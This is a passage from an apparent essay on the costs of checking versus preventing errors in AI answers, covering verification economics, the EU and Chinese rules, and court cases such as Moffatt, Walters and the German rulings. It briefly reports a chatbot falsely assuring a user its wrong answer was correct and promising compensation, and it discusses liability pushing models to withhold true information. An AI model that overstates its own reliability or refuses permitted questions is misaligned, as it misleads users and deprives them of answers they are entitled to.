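The 74% detection rate comes from the full-document group in the CSIRO experiment described in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper et al., 2026). Each check took that group about 46 seconds, or about $0.15 at the participants' pay of $12 an hour. If 5% of claims are false, checking pays when an uncaught error costs more than about $4 (0.153 ÷ (0.05 × 0.74)). If better prevention lowers the error rate to 0.5%, that threshold rises to about $41. These inputs are illustrative, and everyday checks may take longer and catch fewer errors.

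| Aid to the checker | Cost of a check | Errors caught | Break-even loss, 5% false | Break-even loss, 0.5% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | $0.15 | 74% | $4.10 | $41 |
| Retrieved passages | $0.11 | 81% | $2.70 | $27 |
| AI explanation | $0.08 | 40% | $4.20 | $42 |

Checking with AI explanations costs the least but has the highest break-even loss, because people who used them missed so many errors. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule for choosing between two checks. The one that catches more errors is worth its extra cost if that cost is less than the total loss from the additional errors it catches. Checking with passages costs about 2.5 cents more than checking with explanations and catches twice as many errors. At a 5% error rate, passages are the better choice for any claim worth checking.

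The break-even figures are a little low because the formula leaves out false alarms. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that if false alarms cost nothing, a checker could catch every error by rejecting everything. The full-document group rejected about 9% of correct answers. If each false alarm caused 50 cents of unnecessary work, the break-even loss at a 5% error rate would rise from about $4.10 to $5.30. Someone also has to correct the errors that checkers find. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes the cost of this rework in its model, so catching an error saves the loss minus that cost.

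The person who decides whether to check AI output may not bear the loss if it is wrong. A lawyer who skips a check saves a few minutes, but the client may lose the case. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI work is getting cheaper faster than checking it is, and that this pushes companies to use the work unchecked.

### What checks cost in practice

Finding evidence takes longer than comparing a claim with a document. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people investigated claims in news articles and reached an average of six verdicts in 24.3 minutes, or about four minutes each. At $12 an hour, a verdict costs $0.81. If they also caught 74% of errors, checking would save money when each uncaught error costs more than about $22 if 5% of claims are false, or $219 if 0.5% are false.

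Expert checkers cost more but don't always catch more errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If a doctor's time costs $120 an hour, each check takes 46 seconds and catches 30% of errors, and 5% of messages contain an error, checking breaks even when an error would cost about $102. A serious medical error could easily cost more, so the check would be worth doing even though it missed 70% of errors.

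Surveys of office workers suggest that checking and correcting AI output takes up a good part of the time AI saves. In a Workday survey of 3,200 employees, reported by Quartz, most said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, but Workday found that about 37% of the saved time went on correcting, clarifying or rewriting poor output. Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026) lists fact-checking as part of this rework. In another survey, described in the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*, workers saved about 11 hours a week but spent more than six checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. These are workers' own estimates, and much of the rework probably concerned style or missing detail rather than false claims.

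GDPval, an OpenAI test based on professional tasks, gives another measure of how much time review takes. Lijo (2026) notes in *Counting the Bandages* that OpenAI's announcement said leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But when an expert had to review every result and redo the failures, using GPT-5 was only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast as having an expert work alone. Review time would have limited even a perfect model to 3.6 times the expert's speed. GPT-5 is now an old model, but a better one would still face this limit unless its work were also quicker to review.

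Software is much cheaper than people, but it still costs money. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), Huang, Wu and colleagues found that automated verification of false articles cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating them. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), each run of a medical question-answering system cost about 1.7 cents. Kim and colleagues found that language models cost about 100 times as much per citation as rule-based programs.

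Using software to choose which claims people check can lower the break-even loss. Suppose a tool costs half a cent per claim, catches 91% of errors and wrongly flags 15% of true claims, like Claude Opus 4.7 in the citation test. If 5% of claims are false, the tool flags about 19% of all claims. If people check only those and catch 74% of the errors among them, the tool and the checkers together catch about 67% of all errors for 3.4 cents per claim. The break-even loss falls from about $4 to $1. People's time still accounts for about 85% of the cost, and they spend most of it on false alarms.

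A tool that gathers evidence can also save reviewers time. In *FactReview* (2026), master's and doctoral students reviewing research papers without help found 5.6 known problems per paper in 95.6 minutes. With software that extracts a paper's claims, gathers evidence and sometimes reruns experiments, they found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes. The model calls cost $3.20 per paper, so the time saved would cover them if a reviewer's time were worth more than about $2.70 an hour. When the software completed an experiment, the average total was $14.40, which would raise the break-even value to about $12 an hour.

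### What a lower error rate is worth

Prevention that lowers the error rate by one percentage point across a billion unchecked claims removes 10 million errors. If each would have cost $0.10, the improvement is worth $1 million, so it pays if it adds less than that to *F*. Spending $0.15 to check a claim would cost more than the $0.10 error it might catch, so prevention has its clearest advantage when losses are this small. The inputs are again illustrative, and the value depends heavily on *L*. At one cent per error, the same improvement is worth $100,000.

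Some fixed costs are small compared with a developer's budget. The data filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, still gives $25 per million tokens for further training of GPT-4.1, a discontinued model that only existing customers can train. The model immunization experiment mixed 1,611 corrected falsehoods with about 20 times as much other material. If each of the roughly 32,000 examples contained 200 tokens, one pass through them would cost about $160 at that price. The human work behind the corrections would have cost about $77,000 at $12 an hour if each fact check had taken four hours, so the computing may be the cheaper part of this kind of prevention.

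Grounding answers in web searches is a kind of prevention whose cost grows with use. OpenAI charges developers $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the price of the text the model reads. If a search returns 8,000 tokens and GPT-6.2 Sol reads them at $2 per million, grounding one answer costs 2.6 cents. For an answer with ten claims, that is 0.26 cents per claim, or $2.6 million for a billion claims. If each error costs $0.10, grounding would have to lower the error rate by 2.6 percentage points to pay for itself, or by 7.4 points with the more expensive GPT-6.2 Astra. These are retail prices, and a company that runs its own search engine presumably pays less. Even so, searching before every answer may be wasteful when many questions are trivial or the model would answer them correctly anyway.

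When a model is widely used, one improvement to it can prevent many errors. The Decoder reports that the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times on 4,326 searches, using a standard set of factual questions. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October with Gemini 2, and 91% in February with Gemini 3. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, multiplies the remaining 9% error rate by Google's search volume to get about 225 billion wrong overviews a year, which implies 2.5 trillion overviews in total. On those figures, the improvement of six percentage points would prevent 150 billion errors a year.

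To catch that many, people would have to check about 54% of the older model's overviews, at a detection rate of 74%. At 46 seconds each, this would take about 17 billion hours a year, worth $207 billion at $12 an hour. The true total could be very different because the test questions were not a sample of real searches. Google also had other reasons to upgrade the model, so only part of Gemini 3's cost should count as a cost of preventing errors.

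### Work that serves many readers

The comparison with Google favours prevention because an enormous number of people use the same improvement. Prevention is less efficient for facts that few people ask about. An employee might take 20 minutes to find Wexcombe's polling hours and add them to a list that a chatbot uses, which is as long as 26 readers would spend in total if each checked for 46 seconds. Maintaining the list saves a great deal of work if thousands of voters ask, but if only ten do, they would spend less time in total checking the answer themselves, provided they actually did.

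*F* also recurs with every election and every new model, so a company that releases models more often spreads each *F* over less use. Fixing facts such as Dora Pell's birthday one at a time is even less worthwhile, because there are millions of them and hardly anyone asks about any particular one. Abstention and grounding work better for such facts because they don't require a person to research each one in advance.

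Human checking can also serve many readers. An eight-hour fact check takes as long as 626 separate 46-second checks, or about 120 of the four-minute investigations. If the published finding reaches more people than that, it may save time overall, especially if chatbots retrieve it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) similarly argues that every reader who wants to verify a scientific paper's argument has to reconstruct it, so an author who makes it slightly easier to check saves each of them a little work.

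Professional fact-checkers complete far too few checks to cover chatbot answers one by one. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate of about 110,000 fact checks a year worldwide, or 300 a day. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT alone about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Many messages ask for help with writing and contain nothing to fact-check, but no realistic increase in staff would close a gap this large. Fact-checkers can still help a lot by prioritizing falsehoods that many people ask about.

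*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human effort in AI-assisted work and finds that when people have to review the output, their effort grows in proportion to the amount of output. Easier verification reduces the effort needed for each item, but the total still doubles when output doubles.

### Checking only the claims that matter

Checkers can keep costs down by choosing which claims to check. The table compares three policies for a million claims, of which 5% are false. An uncaught error costs $0.10 in 990,000 of the claims and $100 in the other 10,000. Checking a claim costs $0.15, and checks catch 74% of errors.

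| What people check | Cost of checks | Loss from uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $54,950 | $54,950 |
| The 10,000 high-stakes claims | $1,530 | $17,950 | $19,480 |
| Everything | $153,330 | $14,290 | $167,620 |

Checking everything costs three times as much as checking nothing, while checking the right 1% lowers the total cost by almost two thirds. Judged only by the average loss per error, no checking would seem worthwhile, because that average is $1.10 and the break-even is about $4.

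The main difficulty is identifying the high-stakes claims. A developer can guess that questions about medicine, law or voting matter more than questions about films, but the stakes also depend on the reader. A wrong closing time for the polls matters little to someone who is just curious and a great deal to someone planning to vote at 7.30 p.m. Because the expected saving depends on *e* multiplied by *L*, selective checking requires knowing both the stakes, which the reader usually knows better, and how often the model is wrong, which the developer knows better.

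A model's stated confidence can help people find likely errors. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four models on six kinds of document work common in financial firms. The aim was to have no more than 1% of items wrong after people reviewed those with the lowest stated confidence. Without stated confidence, reviewers had no basis for skipping any items and had to check them all. When the models cited sources and stated their confidence, the share to check fell to 49%, and 17 of 20 tests met the limit. Having the models also check their own work reduced the share to 44%, but this took 2.3 times as long as the plain version, and only 16 of 20 tests met the limit.

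At $0.15 per check, skipping 51% of a million items would save about $78,000. The saving may be smaller on difficult material, because most of the documents were artificial and unusually tidy. When models summarised real company filings, their confidence was almost useless for telling right statements from wrong ones, so checkers would have to choose what to check solely by how much an error would matter.

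Qian and Ge propose starting with quick checks that could expose a serious flaw. In their example, two test scores came from different versions of a test. Comparing the versions takes about three seconds, while rerunning the experiment takes 40 minutes of computing and would only confirm one of the scores. They also count the work of making an answer checkable and of finding out whether the checker is reliable, so *c* should include that work as well as the seconds spent on the check itself.

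### How prevention and checking affect each other

Prevention and checking are each worth less when the other works well. In the million-claim example, halving the error rate saves about $27,500 if nobody checks, but $9,000 if people already check the high-stakes claims. Prevention is therefore most valuable for people who never check, a group that probably includes many ordinary chatbot users.

Better AI may reduce the work of careful checkers without reducing the errors left in the finished work. Lijo models a worker who can choose how long to check a draft. If the draft contains an error, finding it takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses 600 minutes later. An extra minute of checking is worthwhile only while the chance that an error remains is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the worker should check each for about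 12 minutes. If only 1% do, less than a minute is enough. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still contain an error when the worker stops. The finished work has fewer errors than this only if the AI is wrong in fewer than 0.85% of drafts, and then the worker should not check at all.

The exact result depends on a simple assumption about how quickly people find errors, and Lijo shows that the result does not hold for other search patterns. It also requires the worker to know the AI's error rate. A worker who believes a fairly unreliable AI is ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes of working time per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the later damage is included. To decide that checking is unnecessary by showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%, somebody would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error.

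People miss a larger share of things when they are rare, and this prevalence effect could raise the break-even loss further. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that students looking at blood cell images missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when these made up 10% of the images. The majority verdict of seven people had a slightly higher miss rate, because each person was more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell. If the detection rate for false claims fell from 74% to 37% as errors became rarer, the break-even loss at a 0.5% error rate would be about $83 instead of $41. Medical images are very different from text, so the size of the effect for AI answers is unknown.

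The formula can be badly wrong if prevention and checking miss the same errors. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are false, and checkers catch 90% of the 400 ordinary errors but only 10% of the 100 stubborn ones, such as the Wexcombe battle legend. The table shows what happens if people check every claim.

| Prevention | Ordinary errors | Stubborn errors | Detection rate | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
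| None | 400 | 100 | 74% | 130 |
| Removes 300 ordinary errors | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| Removes all 100 stubborn errors | 400 | 0 | 90% | 40 |

Removing 300 ordinary errors lowers the error rate by 60% but uncaught errors by only 23%, because checkers would have found most of the removed errors anyway. Someone who assumed the detection rate stayed at 74% would expect 52 uncaught errors instead of 100. Removing only the 100 stubborn errors reduces uncaught errors much more, even though it lowers the overall error rate less.

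Shared errors also limit what a second AI checker adds. In the cardiology experiment, human auditors judged 235 of the first AI verifier's objections mistaken. A second AI verifier rejected only 52% of these and repeated the rest.

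## Who is required to prevent errors and who is required to check

The party that could most easily prevent an error often isn't the one harmed by it. Laws and court rulings can change this by requiring somebody to prevent errors or pay for the harm they cause. Lawyers already have to verify what they file, but most people who use chatbots have no such duty. Regulators in the EU and China have put most of the responsibility on developers and on businesses that deploy AI systems. Courts are now deciding whether those companies can shift that responsibility to users by giving them a warning.

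### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires both prevention and checking, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Under Article 10, the data developers use to train and test such a system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The standard depends on the system's purpose, so a hiring system needs accurate employment records, but the Act doesn't require anyone to check whether its training text gives the right history of Wexcombe.

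Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Developers must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

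Neither Article 10 nor Article 14 applies yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, they will not cover most chatbot answers. A research tool that a judge uses to interpret the law can count as high-risk, but a lawyer's chatbot generally does not. A chatbot that tells voters when the polls close does not count either, because the election category covers only systems meant to influence votes.

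Under a broader duty that took effect in August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models must publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for the summary asks large companies to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Outsiders could compare this list with ratings of news sites. But developers don't have to show that the text was true, or explain how they filtered it for accuracy.

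The Act also offers little to someone a chatbot has already described falsely. In a case against Google, a regional court in Munich noted that, beyond any claims under existing law, the Act provides only for a complaint to a regulator (LG München I, 2026).

### China's rules on training text

China's generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the general public and address truthfulness more directly. Article 7 requires providers to take effective measures to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data. An earlier draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version requires only effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable.

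A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, turned the general duties into numbers:

- Developers should not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or otherwise harmful under China's internet rules.
- People must examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the whole training set, and at least 96% must pass.
- Keyword searches or classifiers must examine at least 10% of the training set, and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

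An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, most of which concern politics, discrimination, commercial misconduct or the rights of others. The list includes harmful false information. Inaccuracy alone counts only for services with special safety needs, such as medical information, so the Wexcombe battle legend would pass. The current version, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, grew out of this document and took effect in November 2025.

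A sample of 4,000 items is large enough to estimate the rate of a common problem. If 4% of items are bad, the standard error is only about 0.3 percentage points. But the sample will probably miss a rare problem. In the medical experiment by Alber and colleagues, one training token in 100,000 was enough to do harm. If one item in 100,000 were false, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 4% chance of including a false item. At an hour per item, 100 people could check the whole sample for truth in a week.

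A Chinese court has since considered what providers owe users when an answer is merely wrong. A user named Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. The chatbot's replies included an assurance that the information was right, a promise of 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and a suggestion to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost in December 2025.

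CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) reports that the court required providers to review content strictly for illegality, but found it technically infeasible to review every answer for accuracy. Instead, providers must warn users prominently and use industry-standard accuracy measures, with stricter requirements in fields such as healthcare. The court found that the provider had done both and that the plaintiff, Liang, had suffered no actual loss.

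### Moffatt and Walters

People often cite two North American cases to argue for opposite rules. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. It said customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

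In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on its website. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected both arguments. He found that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have been a language model.

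In the other case, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Mark Walters, an American radio host, was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court dismissed the claim in May 2025. Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the court gave three reasons, each sufficient for dismissal.

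The first reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because Riehl had seen repeated notices from OpenAI that ChatGPT could be wrong. AEI, an American think tank, notes that ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open the link to the lawsuit and had no information from the period when the lawsuit began. The second reason was that Walters had not shown fault on OpenAI's part. The third was that Walters could not recover damages because he had admitted that he suffered no harm.

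The outcomes are compatible because the facts differed. Moffatt reasonably believed an airline's statement about its own fares and lost money, while Riehl already doubted ChatGPT's answer and established within 90 minutes that it was false. The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls the grounds of the Walters decision narrow and points to harder cases, such as when the reader doesn't know that chatbots hallucinate or the company ignores repeated complaints.

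The kind of warning matters too. ChatGPT's statement that it couldn't open the link gave Riehl a reason to distrust that answer, whereas a standing notice that AI can make mistakes appears beside true and false answers alike. The Prindle Institute (2026), which publishes essays on ethics, argues that a person who makes a false statement remains responsible for it even after reminding others that anyone can be wrong. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that defamation suits over hallucinations would be pointless if standing notices were a complete defence. Companies could then escape liability with a sentence that barely reduced people's belief in subtle falsehoods in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues.

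### Rulings from 2026

German courts have given less weight to users' ability to check. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty clinic whose chatbot had described its two directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has that qualification. The chatbot also gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the website itself had never called the directors specialists. The clinic said that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the clinic's own texts, which would mean that the chatbot hallucinated the false titles.

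The clinic argued that consumers know AI answers need a fact check. The court found no basis for this and said many people trust computers more because they consider them less prone to error than humans. It added that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot it expected customers to distrust. The court cited no survey for its view of consumers, but the browsing studies suggest that few people check.

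After the complaint, the clinic had easily fixed the problem by telling the chatbot to answer neutrally and adding a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court concluded that the clinic could reasonably have done this before launch. The filter would probably also stop the chatbot from confirming the qualifications of any real specialists at the clinic. The court allowed an appeal.

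Two weeks later, the Munich court ruled on Google's AI Overviews. When someone searched for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the overview answered yes and linked the publisher to dubious companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew that they should. The court replied that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it, just as a newspaper is liable for a misleading front page. Google could have compared the overview with its sources, and the feature would lose much of its value if users had to do this every time. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the legal theory more unusual than the falsehood, because the court treated Google as directly responsible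 for the overview. The court considered limiting the duty to check to cases where somebody had complained, but it didn't need to decide because the publisher had complained and Google still hadn't made the comparison. Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

The German results are closer to Walters than they first appear. The German plaintiffs mainly wanted orders to stop the false statements, which a court can grant without finding the company at fault. Walters wanted damages, which require fault under American defamation law.

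A pending American case may test how far warnings protect a company that already knows about the problem. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that Google's AI tools invented sexual assault accusations against him and a criminal record. All 22 statements in the suit came after Starbuck sent two letters to Google's legal department in the summer of 2025. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the case continue in July (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Google had relied on *Walters* and on its own warnings, but Adams had no evidence yet of what the warnings said or who saw them. In *Walters*, nobody had shown that OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. If Starbuck proves that his letters identified the same falsehoods, Google will find it harder to argue that it didn't know.

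### Making the cheapest avoider pay

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way is to place the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, since that party then has a reason to act whenever prevention costs less than the harm. Who can most cheaply avoid the harm from an error in an AI answer depends on the claim.

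| Claim | What the developer can do | What the deployer can do | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare drug interaction | Train the model to decline, or connect it to a drug database | Have a pharmacist review the answer | Ask a pharmacist |
| A court case in a legal brief | Look up every citation before showing it | Require lawyers to check | Look up and read the case |
| A company's refund policy | Little, without the company's help | Supply the current policy and test the chatbot | Find the policy or call the company |

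A developer can't research every rare medical fact in advance, but it can train the model to decline when unsure. A patient at home may have no way to recognise a wrong answer. Calabresi's principle therefore suggests making the developer liable for a confident guess, but not for "I don't know". In a hospital, a pharmacist who already reviews prescriptions may be the cheaper safeguard.

Lawyers are usually expected to check legal citations, since they can find out in about a minute whether a case exists. But a company that sells a legal research tool can have software look up every citation for every customer, probably for less than a minute of a lawyer's time would cost. The company may therefore be able to prevent invented cases at the lowest cost, particularly when the user has no lawyer. The lawyer is still better placed to judge whether a real case supports the argument, because that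 depends on the rest of the brief.

The refund policy is the easiest case. If 10,000 customers each spent a minute checking it, that would take 167 hours, while one employee could probably correct the chatbot in a day. Air Canada also knew its own policy, which the developer of a general-purpose model would not know. The decision in Moffatt fits Calabresi's principle well, although Rivers based it on the ordinary law of negligence.

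### Objections to putting liability on developers

Developers can't foresee every question. In Walters, the court warned that if knowing a model can make mistakes were enough to establish negligence, OpenAI could not operate ChatGPT without liability, however careful it was. This is a good argument against automatic damages for every error, but it is weaker when the question was predictable or somebody had already reported the mistake. The Hamm court thought patients would obviously ask about doctors' qualifications, but it did not decide what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

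Liability can also make a model too cautious. Damages work like the penalty for wrong answers in Kalai and colleagues' scoring proposal. If a developer must pay for a model's false statements about people but loses nothing when the model declines to answer, the developer has a reason to make it withhold true information too. A voter might then get no answer about a candidate's real criminal conviction.

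Users and victims, by contrast, can't see how the system produced an answer. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* notes that proving a defamation claim may require technical information about how the model generated the statement. Aesthetify argued in its defence that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or missing safeguards had caused the error, but the Hamm court held the clinic responsible.

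Legislators can reduce the problem without making companies liable for everything. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others share the fault, which may include a user who didn't check the output. New EU product liability rules apply to software sold from December 9, 2026. They let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some technically complex cases, presume that a product was defective. The EU rules cover injuries and damaged property, but not a lost refund or a damaged reputation.

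A duty to check can also change who takes the blame without reducing errors. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Suppose a company requires an employee to approve 2,000 chatbot answers in an eight-hour day. That leaves about 14 seconds for each, less than a third of the time that people in the CSIRO experiment took with the full document. The company could show a regulator 2,000 approvals a day even if the employee caught almost nothing. Instead of counting approvals, a regulator could require the company to slip known errors into the queue and report how many the employee catches.
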